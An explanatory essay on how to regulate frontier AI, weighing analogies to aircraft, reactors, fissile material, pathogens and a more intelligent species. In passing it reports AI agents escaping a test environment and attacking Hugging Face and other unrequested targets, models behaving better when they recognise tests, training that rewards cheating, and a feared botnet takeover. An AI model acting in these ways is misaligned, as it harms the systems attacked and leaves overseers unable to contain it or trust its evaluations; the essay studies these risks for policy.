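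One advantage of AI is that investigators could run a preserved model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, which they can't do with a pilot who died in a crash. OpenAI reports that in one such test, the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Such a finding helps prevent a repeat, but it doesn't explain how the model acquired the tendency.

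### When an investigation comes too late

Like trial and error, investigation works only for failures that people notice and survive. It also takes time. The inquiry into the Pittsburgh crash took four and a half years, but its findings were still useful because thousands of 737s were in service. AI models change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI's report in August called Astra its next model, and by December the company had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, when California's lawsuit had barely begun.

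An inquiry can still be useful after a model is gone if investigators find a fault in how the developer trains or tests models, just as the Comet inquiry helped the makers of later airliners. If a training method rewards cheating, the next model trained with it may cheat too. Investigators would have to publish such findings before the next training run, much as the NTSB issues urgent recommendations before it completes an inquiry. Someone would then have to check whether the new model still had the fault.

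## Are nuclear materials or pathogens a better comparison?

Recalls, test flights and accident investigations all depend on people surviving a failure and correcting it. People who doubt that this will be possible with AI prefer to compare it to nuclear technology, deadly pathogens or a species more intelligent than humans. These comparisons imply different rules, and the nuclear one can mean two different things.

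### Reactors and bombs

A nuclear reactor is an accident hazard. Its owner wants to run it safely, so the regulator mainly checks that the owner can. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and to run it, and NRC inspectors work at every plant.

A nuclear weapon is a security hazard, because the danger comes from people who want to cause an explosion. Governments therefore restrict who may possess fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) track this material in countries that have promised not to build bombs.

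Hinton's prediction of an AI "Chernobyl" concerns the accident hazard. *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen 2026, in Danish) describes such an event as a catastrophe that could paralyse whole societies. Amodei's remark about "weaponizable nuclear materials" concerns the security hazard. Unlike the damage from a reactor accident, the damage from a nuclear war may have no limit.

The 43 works that Hatz (2025) reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* include comparisons of AI to both nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. Researchers who study safety rules within one country mostly use the reactor comparison. They recommend a single expert regulator and want developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Hatz finds them fairly optimistic, while researchers who study rivalry between countries use the weapons comparison and have more doubts about whether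 nuclear methods would work for AI.

Many of the doubts about the nuclear comparison concern the differences between plutonium and model weights. Plutonium is scarce, radioactive and hard to make. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, and inventory records would show the loss if someone stole that much. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy gives off no radiation. The weights also have many civilian uses, so possessing them is little evidence of a person's intentions.

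Advanced chips resemble fissile material more closely, because few companies can make them and the largest models require large numbers of them. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, want governments to control chips for this reason. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controls on chips could fail once someone releases a trained model's weights.

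Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose it falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take, three years later,

10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²³ operations

A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would have more developers to watch each time.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we can learn from failures too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, when each could destroy the other. Other countries would probably raise the same objection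 to an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that controls on plutonium would work on software.

### Pathogens

Unlike plutonium, a pathogen can make more of itself. AI models have mostly spread because people copied them, but an agent that broke into computers and installed itself on each one would spread like an infection. Whether the spread stayed limited would depend on R, the average number of further computers each copy reached.

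American laboratories handle microbes at four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work with harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Pathogens have still escaped. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. She was the last person known to die of the disease. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from an institute in Beijing. Nine people fell ill, and one of them died. OpenAI's agents similarly escaped from their test environment before they attacked Hugging Face.

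A laboratory usually knows from earlier patients how dangerous its microbes are, but a developer learns what a new model can do only during and after training. A careful laboratory treats an unidentified microbe as dangerous until tests suggest otherwise, and developers could do the same with a new model.

Frontier models also differ from pathogens in that most of their benefit comes from use outside the company that built them, so permanent containment would forfeit most of it. A laboratory can study Ebola to prevent the disease without ever releasing the virus. Biosafety rules therefore suit the period between a model's training and its release better than the period afterward.

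AI that helps someone make a pathogen is a separate problem. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse. When AI is used this way, the hazard is a real virus, and governments can also act on laboratories and the suppliers of their materials.

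### A more intelligent species

Reactors, plutonium and viruses are all things that people own or handle. Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem" instead compares AI to a more intelligent species. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Humans gained this power without having any defect that an inspector could have found. If AI is similar, a model could pass every product test and still end human control.

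Two differences weaken the comparison between AI systems and early humans. Evolution made humans compete for food and territory, whereas AI systems get their goals from training, although they might still seek resources to achieve those goals. Early humans also needed nothing from gorillas, but AI systems need people to supply electricity and chips, which protects people only while that need lasts.

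Developers choose how to build AI, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans turned out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The difference from the gorillas' position is real, but it helps only if developers can tell which choices make a model safe.

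The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, horses and local allies, and they brought smallpox. Domination therefore doesn't require greater intelligence, so AI might be dangerous even if it isn't more intelligent than people.

The species comparison is weak evidence about how likely a takeover is, because it rests on very few cases and none of them involved a species designing its successor. But it shows why a search for defects might miss the danger.

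### From testing products to restricting builders

| Comparison | What governments control | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, aircraft, medicines | Whether a product may go on sale | Tests before release |
| Reactors | Who may build and run a plant | Licences for developers, inspectors on site |
| Fissile material | Who may possess it | Limits on chips and model weights |
| Pathogens | How laboratories contain them | Secure sites for training and internal use |
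| A more intelligent species | No precedent | A ban until people know how to keep control |

Different AI systems may need different comparisons. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) suggests that some may resemble leaded petrol, a useful product whose makers ignored warnings. Others may resemble dynamite, a tool that soon became a weapon. For these, the essay recommends giving defenders good tools. Mustard gas was useful only for causing harm. Armies first used it in 1917, and countries agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1925. Most frontier models are far too useful to compare with mustard gas.

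*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, calls for federal agencies to publish a hazard scale for AI within six months, modelled on both the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and have full access to their models.

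Such a scale would rate what a model could do. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* instead rates harm that has already happened, in 13 categories with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would rank low for physical harm, but a hazard scale could still rank the agents involved as dangerous. Assigning the hazard level would be hard. The Department of Energy can sort a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, but AI examiners would have to rely on tests of ability and behaviour, which a model may recognise as tests.

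In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a commission to regulate AI and names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a precedent. His commission could issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats, but he leaves open whether it should license developers. Congress set up the NRC as an independent agency, but Sunstein thinks recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that Congress could do the same for AI. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) considers a regulator controlled by the White House a mistake and argues for independent standards and audits instead.

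Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This requirement, which they call licensing, is closer to drug approval than to reactor licensing because it applies at release, whereas reactor licensing begins before construction.

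People who describe the danger in severe terms don't always propose drastic measures. In their coalition letter, ARI and others call the risks "plausibly existential" but ask for binding standards and independent audits, which aircraft makers already face. Hatz describes a much more drastic proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the AI infrastructure it needs.

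### Did nuclear regulation stop useful building?

Critics of nuclear regulation say it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that people burned coal instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and no reactor that a company applied to build after then entered service until 2023. By a common estimate, coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes far fewer than one. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each one that replaced coal would save roughly 200 lives a year. An equally strict AI agency might delay useful medicines that AI could help develop.

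Regulation was only part of the cause. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than American utilities had expected in the 1970s, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. The reactor that opened at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 was about seven years late, partly because of construction faults and a contractor's bankruptcy. France built most of its reactors between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, also under government control. Its record suggests that a country can build reactors quickly under strict oversight when its government wants them.

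Licensing can also leave defenders without the tools that attackers have. Changing Lanes recounts that the Prussians used dynamite against French fortifications in 1870, but the French could not do the same because France was still licensing dynamite production when war broke out. A strict AI regime would need something like the early access for defenders that Trump's June order allows.

### Signs that the product comparison no longer fits

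The comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs fails when harm from AI can spread far beyond its users, or when people can no longer stop and correct the harm.

| Sign | Why it matters | How early it might come |
|---|---|---|
| In a controlled trial, a model enables novices to do most of the work needed to make a dangerous virus | The harm could reach people who never used the model | Before release, if testers run the trial in time |
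| Agents keep running on outside computers while defenders try to remove them | A recall would not stop the failure | Too late, unless it happens first in a closed test |
| AI systems carry out the most important AI research without people | Faults could multiply faster than people correct them | Early, but only the developer might know |
| Models behave well only when they recognise a test | Approval before release would prove little | Uncertain, because the test results would look good |

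As of December 2026, the evidence was partial. AI still could not do the most important research by itself, but some models had behaved better when they seemed to recognise that they were being tested.

A sign is useful only if

time from sign to danger > time to notice it + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out

In June, Amodei thought it was too early to write stricter rules, but by September he wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026)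 reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called for a slowdown.

Amodei had moved beyond the product comparison in at least one respect, since no regulator limits how fast carmakers may improve their cars, but he did not say that AI now resembled fissile material. If his estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, a law first drafted when the signs appeared would probably come too late. Congress took 26 months to create the Federal Aviation Agency after the Grand Canyon collision. A government that meant to wait for the signs would do better to pass its stricter rules in advance and specify which sign would bring them into force.

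### Whether to wait

Some people want to prepare now and restrict AI development later. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). In July, staff at several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point, Fortune (2026) reported.

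Others, such as the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would not wait. He denies that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, is inevitable, and in *How to not build AGI* (2025) he proposes that people prevent anyone from building it. Amodei's position is now between these two. He would slow development, but in his November essay he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

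The AI auditor Anna August doesn't expect a pause in AI development, because no company or country can risk stopping first. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) calls for developers to register frontier models, report incidents by a legal deadline, and undergo independent audits that cover testing. These measures would make early warning signs easier to see without slowing anyone down, though someone would still have to act on them.

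Much of the disagreement is about how likely a usable warning is. If people wait, and always respond successfully to a warning that comes in time, then

remaining risk = chance that the danger is real × chance that no usable warning comes first

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if no warning comes in time. If a timely warning would come in four cases out of five, the remaining risk is 2%; if it would come in only one out of five, the risk is 8%. Even 2% is very high for a catastrophe that could kill a large part of humanity, so anyone arguing for waiting also needs evidence that acting early would do too much harm or fail. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is an argument of that kind.

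People may also disagree about whether an incident is a warning. Amodei saw the Hugging Face breach as a reason to slow down, while LeCun blamed it on a badly designed sandbox. Those who want to wait can explain away each new incident as an ordinary engineering failure unless they say beforehand what would change their minds.
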